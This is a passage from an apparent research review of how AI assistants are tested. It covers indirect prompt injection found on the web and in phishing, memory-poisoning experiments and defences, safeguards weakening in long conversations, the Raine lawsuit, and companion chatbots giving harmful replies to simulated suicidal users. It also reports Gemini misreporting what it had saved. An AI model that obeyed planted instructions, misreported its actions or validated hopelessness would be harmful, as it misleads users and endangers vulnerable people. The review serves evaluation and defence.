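Nassi and colleagues list several reasons sceptics have had to rate the risk as low, including the small number of known attacks outside laboratories and the many academic attacks that fail against real systems. Their experiments answer the second objection, but because the researchers attacked only themselves, they can't show that anyone else is carrying out such attacks.

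Google researchers looked for attacks on the public web by searching Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They had Gemini sort the results and then checked them by hand. Much of what they found was educational material, and many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete files on the user's computer. Most of these looked like experiments by individual website owners, and the researchers saw little sign of the advanced methods published in 2025.

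The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's results with those of the security firm Forcepoint. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

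Later findings are stronger evidence of criminal interest. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers a campaign that the security firm Barracuda described in October. The emails carried a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions that could make the recipient's AI assistant describe the message as genuine or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

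This is good evidence that people are attempting the attacks but weaker evidence that the attacks succeed, since an assistant may ignore a hidden instruction on a web page. A search of public pages would also miss the attackers who most concerned Nassi and colleagues, such as a jealous spouse, a stalker or a burglar who sends one invitation to one person. The victim might not notice either. Someone whose ChatGPT hotel search returned the wrong city would probably blame the hotel app or an ordinary AI mistake. Email and calendar providers are best placed to count such messages, and they could publish how many they block and how many get through.

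## Stage-by-stage experiments on memory

A malicious email or document usually does its damage in the conversation where the assistant reads it. If the assistant saves something from it to persistent memory, the damage can come weeks later, in a new chat that doesn't contain the email or document. The disinformation scenario in Nassi's Gemini study relied on this. To test for this, researchers check whether the assistant stores a false memory, whether a later chat retrieves it, and whether the memory changes what the assistant does.

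### How assistants remember

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of storing memories. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model saves a fact about the user by calling a memory tool. In other systems, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and selects what to keep. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds that some agents summarise a conversation when it ends or grows too long, and store the summary. Some also save a completed task as a procedure for next time.

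The product then has to bring memories into a new chat. The simplest method is to add every saved memory to the model's input, which Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does. A product with a larger store can search for memories that resemble the new question in meaning, or have another model pick out the relevant ones.

A test that ends with the first conversation will miss many memory faults. Suppose a tester uploads a report containing a hidden request to remember that the user prefers a certain bank. The assistant summarises the report correctly but also saves the false preference. The tester reads the summary and records a pass. If she asks about banks from a fresh account, the assistant passes again, because the false memory is in the first account. The fault appears only when she asks about banks in a new chat on that first account.

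### Multiplying the stages

An attack on memory succeeds only if it gets through all three stages, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

Suppose an assistant stores the false memory in 90% of attempts, later chats retrieve half of the stored memories, and 40% of the retrieved memories change the answer. The attack then succeeds in 18% of attempts (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4). Reporting only the 90% write rate would make the attack look five times as successful as it is.

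The 18% applies to one later conversation, but a stored memory can come up in many. Once the memory is in place, each later chat has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of going wrong. If ten later chats were independent, the chance of at least one going wrong would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the whole attack, including storing the memory, would succeed at least once in about 80% of attempts. Real chats are not independent, since some memories never match anything the user asks about, but testers should still say how many later conversations their success rate covers.

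### *Hidden in Memory*

Pulipaka and colleagues studied indirect prompt injections hidden in documents and designed to make an assistant store false memories about its user. They used an automated search to find one wording that worked with many documents and many false memories.

The writing experiment measured how often models stored false memories. It paired 700 false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. Of these, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 were meant to change how an agent acts, for example by making it send files to an outsider. The experiment ran six models in settings that imitated the companies' own products. When the model controlled the memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about the user and 91.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%,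 respectively.

These rates depend heavily on the wording of the attack. An attack adapted from earlier research got GPT-5.5 to store only 4.2% of the false preferences and personal details. The near-perfect write rate is also partly a product-level vulnerability. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, with a different system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents.

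For the later stages, the researchers began a new conversation without the document. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory. In the main experiment, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The researchers tested the later stages separately, then tested all three stages together on five of the models. The table gives the results for preferences and personal details when the later request was related to the false memory, with 100 cases per model.

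| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 96% | 46% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95% | 61% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 88% | 83% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 97% | 83% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99% | 95% | 73% | 69% |

Ranking the models by write rate would be misleading. GPT-5.5 stored every false memory but often did not use it later, while Claude stored fewer and used most of those it retrieved. Their overall rates differ by only six points, which could easily be chance with 100 cases each. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate despite storing 94% of the memories.

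The later request affected the attack's success even more than the model did. When the request was unrelated to the false memory, the whole attack succeeded in at most 1% of cases. An attacker who plants a preference for a bank can expect it to affect questions about banking but little else.

Readers can easily mistake the success rate of one stage for that of the whole attack. The paper's abstract says that retrieved memories led agents to do what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations. The introduction calls these retrieval rates, but the results table lists them as use rates. The 60% figure is for Claude, in tests where the researchers had planted the false memory themselves. When Claude had to store the memory first, the whole attack succeeded in 3% of cases, compared with 60–66% for the other four models.

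Instructions to leak private data were among the hardest to get into memory, but once stored, they were the ones agents followed most often. Models seem less likely to accept such an instruction from a document than from their own memory. A red team that tested only whether instructions get into memory would probably rate data theft as one of the lowest risks.

A model also judged whether each memory had affected the later conversation. It agreed with human annotators in 97.5% of the agent cases but less closely on ordinary conversations, where it is harder to tell whether a remembered preference affected an answer.

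### Two studies of research systems

Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, in 3,240 cases. Both used the same model, so differences between them come mainly from the software around it. OpenClaw stored the false memory in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Of the false memories each agent stored, 17% later influenced OpenClaw and 65% influenced HERMES. These last two percentages combine retrieval and use.

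Multiplying the rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. This is an eightfold difference, although the rates of writing to memory differ only twofold. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap partly to retrieval. HERMES puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when the model calls a search tool.

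Measuring each stage separately also changes how types of attack compare. On OpenClaw, one type got its memory stored in 68% of cases and another in 18%, but the second type's stored memories were much more likely to have an effect later, so their overall success rates were similar, at about 9% and 8%.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, simulated an office assistant that reads email and calendar invitations. They built it with five memory systems from the research literature and four models, and gave each version five days of ordinary work events before the attack. The assistants stored about 98% of the false memories, and about 60% of the attacks changed what the assistant did.

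These systems save almost everything they receive, so the activation rates are more informative than the 98%. They were lowest for ExpeL, at 28% to 63% depending on the model, probably because it uses memories as examples of past work instead of as facts. Another system did relatively well with a small Llama model, but only because that combination often failed to carry out the user's request. A low attack success rate can mean that the assistant works poorly, so testers also need to check that it can do its job.

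### Live products and laboratory builds

| Study | Where researchers tested the later stages | What they tested on live commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Imitations of commercial assistants, and a simulated agent environment | Writing only, in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Kimi |
| Dash and colleagues | Two open-source agents | Nothing |
| Torres and colleagues | Five research memory systems | Nothing |

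None of the three studies followed a false memory through all the stages on a live commercial assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues came closest, trying 25 attacks on each of four assistants' websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these figures show that the laboratory setup was realistic but don't measure how often attacks work. Claude stored all six of the agent instructions tried on its website, although it had stored only 6.5% of such instructions in the laboratory.

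Gemini sometimes said it had saved a memory that didn't appear in its settings, and sometimes said it couldn't save memories although the feature was on. A tester who relied on its replies would have recorded the wrong result in both cases.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found ordinary businesses trying to plant memories in their visitors' assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different messages of this kind in links sent by email. The messages came from 31 companies, one of them a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

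This is good evidence that the idea has spread beyond laboratories, helped by free tools that generate the buttons, but it covers only attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or how many later recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot.

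The laboratory results give some reason to take these attempts seriously. Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial messages were among the easiest to get into memory, and that memories promoting a product or brand affected later answers more often than most other kinds. Unlike a poisoned document, a button sends its request as the user's own message, so a safeguard that treats only documents and web pages as untrusted might let it through.

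### Private facts in the wrong place

Memory can also cause harm when every stored fact is true and nobody is attacking. A user may tell an assistant about her depression while looking for a therapist, then ask it to write to her landlord. If the letter mentions the depression, the assistant has used the memory in the wrong setting. This violates what researchers call contextual integrity, the principle that whether sharing a fact is appropriate depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

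CIMemories, a benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), tests for such failures. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that the benchmark gives a model detailed profiles of invented people and everyday tasks, such as applying for a loan, with labels showing which facts the model may share for each task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models broke these rules for up to 69% of the facts tested. That figure is the worst result, so it doesn't show the typical rate. The profiles are also artificial, and people may disagree about some of the labels.

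Leaks add up as people use an assistant for more tasks. *It Takes Two* (2026) ran CIMemories on a small model and counted a fact as leaked if it had ever appeared where it shouldn't. After 48 tasks, the leak rate was about 26% for the original model and under 5% for a version the researchers had trained to judge what to share. This cumulative measure tends to rise with more tasks, but it suits the problem because a user can't take back a fact once the wrong person has read it.

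*Privacy Collapse* found that further training for other purposes, such as helpfulness, can make models worse at telling necessary facts from inappropriate ones. In one example, a model brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company could therefore weaken its users' privacy by updating the model, without changing the memory feature.

### Agreement with the user

An assistant that remembers a user's opinions may start to repeat them. If it has stored that a user distrusts vaccines, it may give her a more sceptical answer about a new vaccine than it would give a stranger. This effect carries over to new chats, unlike drift within one long conversation.

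*PersistBench* (2026) introduced tests for this kind of flattery and for memories that distort unrelated answers. It noted that earlier memory benchmarks focused on recall and personalization and did not measure whether long-term memory makes a model more agreeable. The poisoning experiments offer indirect evidence that it can. When a later question touched on policy or belief, the models in *Hidden in Memory* sometimes adopted the view in the false memory instead of staying neutral. The models could not distinguish the false memory from a genuine one, so a genuine one would probably have a similar effect.

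A red team can measure this by asking the same question from three accounts: one with no relevant memory, one that remembers a strong opinion and one that remembers the opposite opinion. Some differences are welcome. A vegetarian should get different recipes, and a user with strong political views may reasonably want examples that interest her. The assistant fails if the remembered opinion changes the facts it gives, the risks it mentions or its judgement of whether the user is right.

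### Deletion that leaves traces

Microsoft advises people to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. That helps only if deletion removes the information everywhere. A product that stores individual facts and summaries of past chats may delete a fact but keep a summary that mentions it. It may also keep the original chat and extract the same fact again. In HERMES, a false step could remain in a saved procedure after the user deletes the memory that step came from. Because HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt when a session starts, a deletion during the session might have no effect until the next one.

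These risks are inferred from how the systems work, not from measured failures. Pulipaka and colleagues say they did not systematically test deletion, correction or review by users, and the other two poisoning studies did not report deletion tests.

### A test plan with aged accounts

A new account is poorly suited to testing memory because it has no existing memories to compete with a planted one. In *Hidden in Memory*, existing memories had little effect on how many false memories most models stored, but in one setting Gemini appeared to store about twice as many when it already had genuine ones. Volunteers' own accounts, like those in Fedorinina and colleagues' study, are realistic, but each has a different history and testers can't reset them.

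A red team can age its own accounts by opening several groups on the same plan and giving them the same ordinary conversations over a few weeks, about subjects such as cooking, work and travel. One group would then receive a document containing an attack meant to plant a false fact in the assistant's memory. A second would receive the same document without the attack, and in a third, the user would tell the assistant the fact openly. The fact should be unusual, such as an allergy to a rare fruit, so that the assistant is unlikely to mention it by chance.

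The testers would first check the saved memories in the account settings rather than rely on the assistant's claim that it saved something. They would then open new chats after a day, a week and a month and ask questions both related and unrelated to the fact. Each delay needs its own accounts, because asking about the fact may create a new memory of it. The testers also have to ask the same questions on the same days in accounts that never received the fact, or they could mistake a model update for an effect of memory.

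Outsiders can see what an assistant saved and how it answered, but usually not which memories it retrieved. So they have to measure retrieval and use together as one rate, as Dash and colleagues did. A company's own red team can measure them separately by logging the model's full input.

For the deletion check, the testers would remove the saved fact from half the accounts and ask again in a new chat, both immediately and a week later. If the fact came back, they would also delete the original conversation and repeat the test. A clean result is convincing only with many accounts, because even if the fact returned in none of 30, the true rate of return could still be almost 10% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

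### What protection costs

Turning memory off is the surest protection, but then the user has to explain her diet, job and projects in every chat. Developers have therefore looked for defences that block false memories and keep useful ones.

Pulipaka and colleagues added warnings about untrusted documents to the system prompt. A simple warning reduced GPT-5.5's write rate for preferences and personal details only from 99.8% to 94.6%. A warning refined by an automated search reduced it to 1.2%, and the models still saved facts when users asked them to. But when the researchers adapted their attack to the refined warning, the write rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi. They also checked usefulness only with direct requests to save something, so the results don't show whether the assistant would still save useful information from a document, such as a changed meeting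 time.

Filters built to detect prompt injection also often miss attacks with no obvious signs, such as a false statement that a colleague has changed her email address. In Dash and colleagues' tests, the best filter caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for injections, it detected 85% of commanding emails but only 6% of polite ones.

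Torres and colleagues instead checked each memory twice. Before the assistant saved a memory, a model scored its source, likely usefulness and potential harm, and fixed rules rejected risky entries. A second check removed suspicious memories at retrieval. The strictest version reduced the attack's average success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama. The defence had little effect on answer quality in their simulated working week. For one memory system they examined in detail, the score from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by no more than 0.04 with most models. However, they tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence, which can matter a lot, as Kimi's result shows.

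Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from. An assistant could then remember a fact from an email but ask the user before relying on it to send money or share a file. The assistant would probably be more useful this way than if it refused to learn from emails at all, though they didn't test this. The record would also let the user recognise a planted memory, because a preference she supposedly expressed would have a company's web page as its source.

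## Simulated and real long conversations

Harm can develop within a single chat that goes on for hours, even without an attacker or a false memory planted in an earlier chat. For example, an assistant might direct a user in despair to a crisis line on the first evening, then agree with her several hundred messages later that her situation is hopeless. Researchers study such conversations by simulating the user or by reading real chat logs.

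### More turns or worse turns

Long conversations can be riskier simply because each reply is another chance to fail. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of failure, at least one failure occurs in 18% of 20-turn chats (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 87% of 200-turn chats. This effect is called accumulation, and it occurs even when the assistant is no worse at turn 200 than at turn 1. It differs from degradation, in which the chance of failure per turn rises as the chat goes on.

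People often confuse these claims, but each requires a different fix. If a product's safeguards weaken as a chat gets longer, starting a fresh chat should restore them. If failures only accumulate, a fresh chat doesn't help someone who keeps writing just as much, and the company has to make every reply safer.

It is hard to tell from a short test whether an assistant fails at a constant rate or gets worse as a chat goes on. One assistant might have a 1% chance of failure at every turn, while another has a 0.1% chance at turn 1, 0.2% at turn 2 and so on. After 20 turns, 19% of the degrading assistant's chats contain a failure, almost the same as for the constant one. After 50 turns, the figures are 73% for the degrading assistant and 39% for the constant one.

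Testers therefore need the failure rate at each turn, counting only chats that have not failed yet. This rate can still mislead, because the chats most likely to go wrong do so early, and the safer ones that remain can hide a real decline in the assistant's behavior. Users may also reveal more serious problems as they go on, which can raise the failure rate even though the safeguards haven't changed. A cleaner test sends the same message at turn 5, turn 50 and turn 200 of many similar chats. If the assistant handles it worse after 200 turns about gardening, the cause is probably length, but if it does so only after 200 turns of despair, the cause is more likely the chat's content.

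### Why safeguards might weaken

One possible cause is that early instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. A 1,000-word system prompt makes up half of a 2,000-word input but only 1% of a 100,000-word one, although models don't weigh words simply by their share of the input. Testers who control the input can check for this effect by repeating the instructions near the end.

The product may also drop or summarise older text, because a model can accept only a limited amount. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and the app has cut that message by Thursday, a question that should cause alarm may look routine to the assistant. Testers can remind the assistant of the lost message to see whether its absence caused the failure.

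The model may also match the user's tone. It learned to write by continuing text, and after a hundred bleak, intimate messages, the most likely continuation is another like them. Its own earlier replies also become examples, so one bad answer can make another more likely.

A filter that scores one message at a time can be as accurate at turn 200 as at turn 1 and still miss a danger that appears only when several messages are read together. This would look like degradation to the user, even though no part of the product has become weaker.

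### What OpenAI admitted and changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but break its own rules after many messages over a long period. OpenAI is the company best placed to know this, but it gave no failure rates and did not say how many messages it took. It also said that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

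ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would reroute sensitive chats, and this rerouting complicated the paired tests of ChatGPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October.

OpenAI published measurements later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading found that 91% of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standards, compared with 77% for the August version. For long conversations, OpenAI chose real-world scenarios that were likely to cause failures and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". OpenAI does not specify in the announcement whether this figure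 is a share of conversations or of replies. A 95% rate per conversation would mean that one in 20 conversations failed, while a 95% rate per reply would mean that 64% of 20-turn conversations contained at least one failure, assuming failures were independent.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these hard cases do not represent everyday use. The cases it is trying to catch are rare, but about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 1,500 people in every million.

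In May 2026 OpenAI addressed the problem of messages that look harmless in isolation. It trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a chat and introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry such signs into later chats for a limited time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). These notes are separate from the memory feature that personalises answers. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. It gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

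These are OpenAI's own results on its own tests. They support the claim that ChatGPT improved on cases the company had selected, but outsiders can't use them to tell how often a long conversation still goes wrong.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

OpenAI made its August 2025 admission on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in San Francisco. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of using ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, gives the family's account. OpenAI disputes its allegations.

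The complaint alleges that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework help and later treated it as a confidant, and that the chatbot discouraged him from telling his family about his suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information and encouragement. OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. An image he sent in his final conversation allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of earlier warnings. If true, this would be an example of a filter that ignores context.

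The numbers in the complaint aren't enough to determine whether the safeguards degraded. According to the complaint, flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but Adam's use also grew, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300. Both increased roughly tenfold, so the share of flagged messages may have hardly changed. The flags also count messages about self-harm, not harmful replies. To show degradation, someone would have to compare how ChatGPT replied to similar messages early and late in the record.

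Edelson PC also cites OpenAI's published test scores, alleging that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on tests about self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. If the lower score comes from Production Benchmarks, a set of tests OpenAI describes as deliberately challenging, the drop may partly reflect harder cases instead of longer conversations.

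OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes a passage listing "misuse" and "unauthorized use" among the possible causes. OpenAI also objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. It submitted the transcripts to the court under seal and reported in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

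The complaint alleges that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged over 650 messages a day, so the same record could contain both more than 100 referrals and a series of dangerous replies. A count of referrals does not show what the chatbot did after Adam ignored or rejected them.

CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* reported that the family's legal battle was continuing in 2026. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families suing over several deaths were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

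### Companion apps in a simulated crisis

Simulations avoid some of the difficulties of a court case, because researchers can put the same simulated user in front of several products. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this with six products in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Two were companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. The researchers tested three characters on one of these apps, Character.AI, for a total of eight setups.

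The researchers used clinical research into suicide in Singapore to write six personas, including a teenage girl, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow. Each persona appeared at two stages of crisis, thinking about suicide and planning it. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, played the user for 20 turns. The researchers ran each combination of setup, persona and stage ten times, for a total of 960 conversations, all through the products' public interfaces.

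Another model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness, and seven protective ones, such as encouraging contact with other people. The table shows how often it found harmful behaviour. Some averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each stage or group.

| Setup | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average per conversation |
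|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | about 15 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | about 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

The three Character.AI characters had very different roles but produced similar results, which suggests that the shared model or platform mattered more than the character. Choosing the therapist wouldn't have given a user safer advice.

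When the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the share of GPT-5.5 conversations with at least five harmful behaviours fell from 23% to 10%, while Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful behaviours to 18. In 71% of the planning conversations with companion apps, the judge found at least one reply that glorified suicide, encouraged the user to act or gave harmful practical information.

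A product could recognise a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations and produced five or more harmful behaviours in about the same share. A test that checks only whether a chatbot notices suicidal thoughts would have rated Grok well.

Liao and colleagues call the harm from companion apps "structural" but concede they can't tell whether it comes from training, system prompts or other parts of the product. They didn't run a matching API test, which might have narrowed down the cause.

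Their main results also don't show whether safeguards degraded, because they are totals for whole conversations. Harmful behaviours clustered in some conversations. Claude averaged 1.4 per conversation, so if they had been spread at random, about 75% of its conversations would have contained at least one (1 − e^−1.4), but only 47% did. This may be because some personas were harder to handle, one reply received several flags, or one bad reply led to another. Since the judge labelled each turn, researchers could use the same data to plot the failure rate by turn.

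### After the user refuses help

Real users often decline the help a chatbot suggests. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots with a fixed script in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide or an intention to act. The user declined outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, then changed the subject to medieval history once the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had declined ten times. The study ran 150 conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 2,550.

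Every conversation contained a referral, and 99.7% had one in the first reply. After that, the chatbots differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 user refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Someone who checked only the first reply would have seen almost no difference between these models.

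In all five chatbots that the researchers tested in two versions, the newer version gave up sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. This is compatible with OpenAI's reports of improvement, because the company measured whether answers were safe overall, but it shows that one protective behaviour can become rarer while a company's own scores rise.

Persistence alone is also a poor measure of safety. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated its referrals, but asked whether the user was safe in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping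 her. Nepal and colleagues think this question is important because crisis-support training teaches people to understand and remove such obstacles. They concede that nobody has tested which response to a refusal works best.

The sudden drop in referrals after the user refuses help once also complicates the evidence for degradation. Many chatbots stopped making referrals on the second turn, probably because the user had asked them to, but in a chat log this could look like safeguards weakening as the conversation gets longer. About 54% of conversations contained a new referral after the change of subject, so those chatbots could still make them. These new referrals were much more common when the user had disclosed an intention to act. A study of degradation therefore needs a comparison group in which the user talks for just as long but never declines help.

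The researchers accessed the models through APIs without system prompts and warn that consumer apps may behave differently. The study is strong evidence about how the models behave by default, but the models could rank differently in the apps.

### What simulated users get wrong

A scripted user who declines help ten times in set phrases, whatever the chatbot answers, isn't much like real users, who explain themselves, soften or change their minds. Gemma's personas could at least respond to what the chatbot wrote, but this meant that each product had a slightly different user, as in the 20-turn ChatGPT comparison.

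A language model can also simulate a user poorly. Its training rewards clear, cooperative messages, so it may describe the persona's problems more neatly than a frightened teenager would. It doesn't get tired, fall asleep or return to the chat after a fight with a parent. It may also drift out of its role as the chat goes on, so a change at turn 18 could come from the simulated user instead of the product. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that shifts in the persona's behavior might explain some of the differences between crisis stages.

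They chose 20 turns because most conversations in their trials had "converged" by about turn 15, possibly because both sides were language models and had run out of things to say. Twenty turns is 40 messages, about 6% of what Adam Raine and ChatGPT allegedly exchanged in a single day at the peak. Nepal and colleagues' conversations were shorter still, averaging 16 replies. Both studies show what products do early in a crisis but can't show what happens after weeks.

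Mental-health practitioners reviewed the personas in the companion-app study, which makes them more credible as descriptions. Testing whether the simulation behaves like the people described would require a comparison with real conversations. Researchers could compare message length, how often the subject changes and how people react to a referral. They could also ask clinicians to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. A more direct test would be to check whether products rank in the same order with simulated users as with real ones.

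### Errors by the judge

An automated judge's mistakes accumulate over a conversation, just as failures do. In the companion-app study, GPT-5.4 checked each of 20 replies for nine harmful behaviours, making 180 decisions per conversation. If it wrongly reported harm in 0.3% of those decisions, and the errors were independent, 42% of safe conversations would receive at least one flag. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one flag in 48% and 47% of their conversations, so judge error could account for much of that, but hardly for an average of 12 or more flags per conversation. A 200-turn conversation would have ten times as many chances for a false alarm.

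Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but not the judge's labels. Only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", though the researchers revised their definitions afterwards. In companion apps, this behaviour increased more than any other when the user began planning, from 2.0 to 5.8 instances per conversation. Because the experts disagreed about its definition, that increase is less certain than the overall gap between products. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company.

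Nepal and colleagues compared their judge with a member of the research team, and the two agreed on 90.9% of judgements about 100 replies. Two different models agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a reply contained a referral, so the persistence results are more secure than those about tone or support. Human graders are also an imperfect standard. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies were acceptable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

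### Why real logs seldom show the cause

A real log can prove that a product gave a dangerous answer to a particular person, but not what would have happened with a safer answer or without the chatbot. Someone whose condition is getting worse may write more, write later at night and ask darker questions. Harmful replies would then become more common as the person's health declined, even if the replies had no effect on it.

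Logs also reach researchers selectively. Lawsuits expose logs from the worst cases, and lawyers on each side choose what to quote. Chats that users donate would cover more ordinary use, but donors may leave out the most painful ones, and people who died or stopped using the product can't volunteer. Most logs don't record which model answered, what the system prompt contained or whether a filter was triggered.

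Researchers can narrow down the cause of a bad reply by replaying the user's message with the full conversation before it, with a shortened version, and with none. If the dangerous answer appears only with the full conversation, something in the history contributed to it, though this doesn't show what caused a death. A company can run these replays with its stored models and logs, but outsiders have more difficulty because products change. GPT-4o left ChatGPT's consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, so nobody outside OpenAI can now replay Adam Raine's messages in the product he used.

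## Surveys of assistants built by users

On several platforms, even customers who can't program can build a chatbot and share it with strangers. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, and by March 2024 a crawl of its store had found about 349,000 of them. No red team could examine that many by hand, so researchers take a sample, send each assistant in it the same few test messages and count how many assistants fail.

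### What the builder adds

A custom GPT runs on one of OpenAI's ordinary models. The builder writes instructions, which work like a system prompt, and may upload reference files and connect outside services, known as actions. The builder also gives the assistant a name and picture and chooses which of ChatGPT's own tools it can use. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) found that 53% of GPTs had the code interpreter, a tool that runs programs on OpenAI's servers.

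The model's maker is responsible for the refusals it trained, the platform for its store rules and for what strangers can reach through its tools, and the builder for the instructions, files, name and choice of outside services. OpenAI is both platform and model maker for custom GPTs, but users often don't know the companies behind the outside services that GPTs call through actions. OpenAI requires a link to a privacy policy for each of these services but doesn't review the policy, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). Of the 109 outside domains in that study, 92 had a policy that opened. One GPT's policy link went to a placeholder address.

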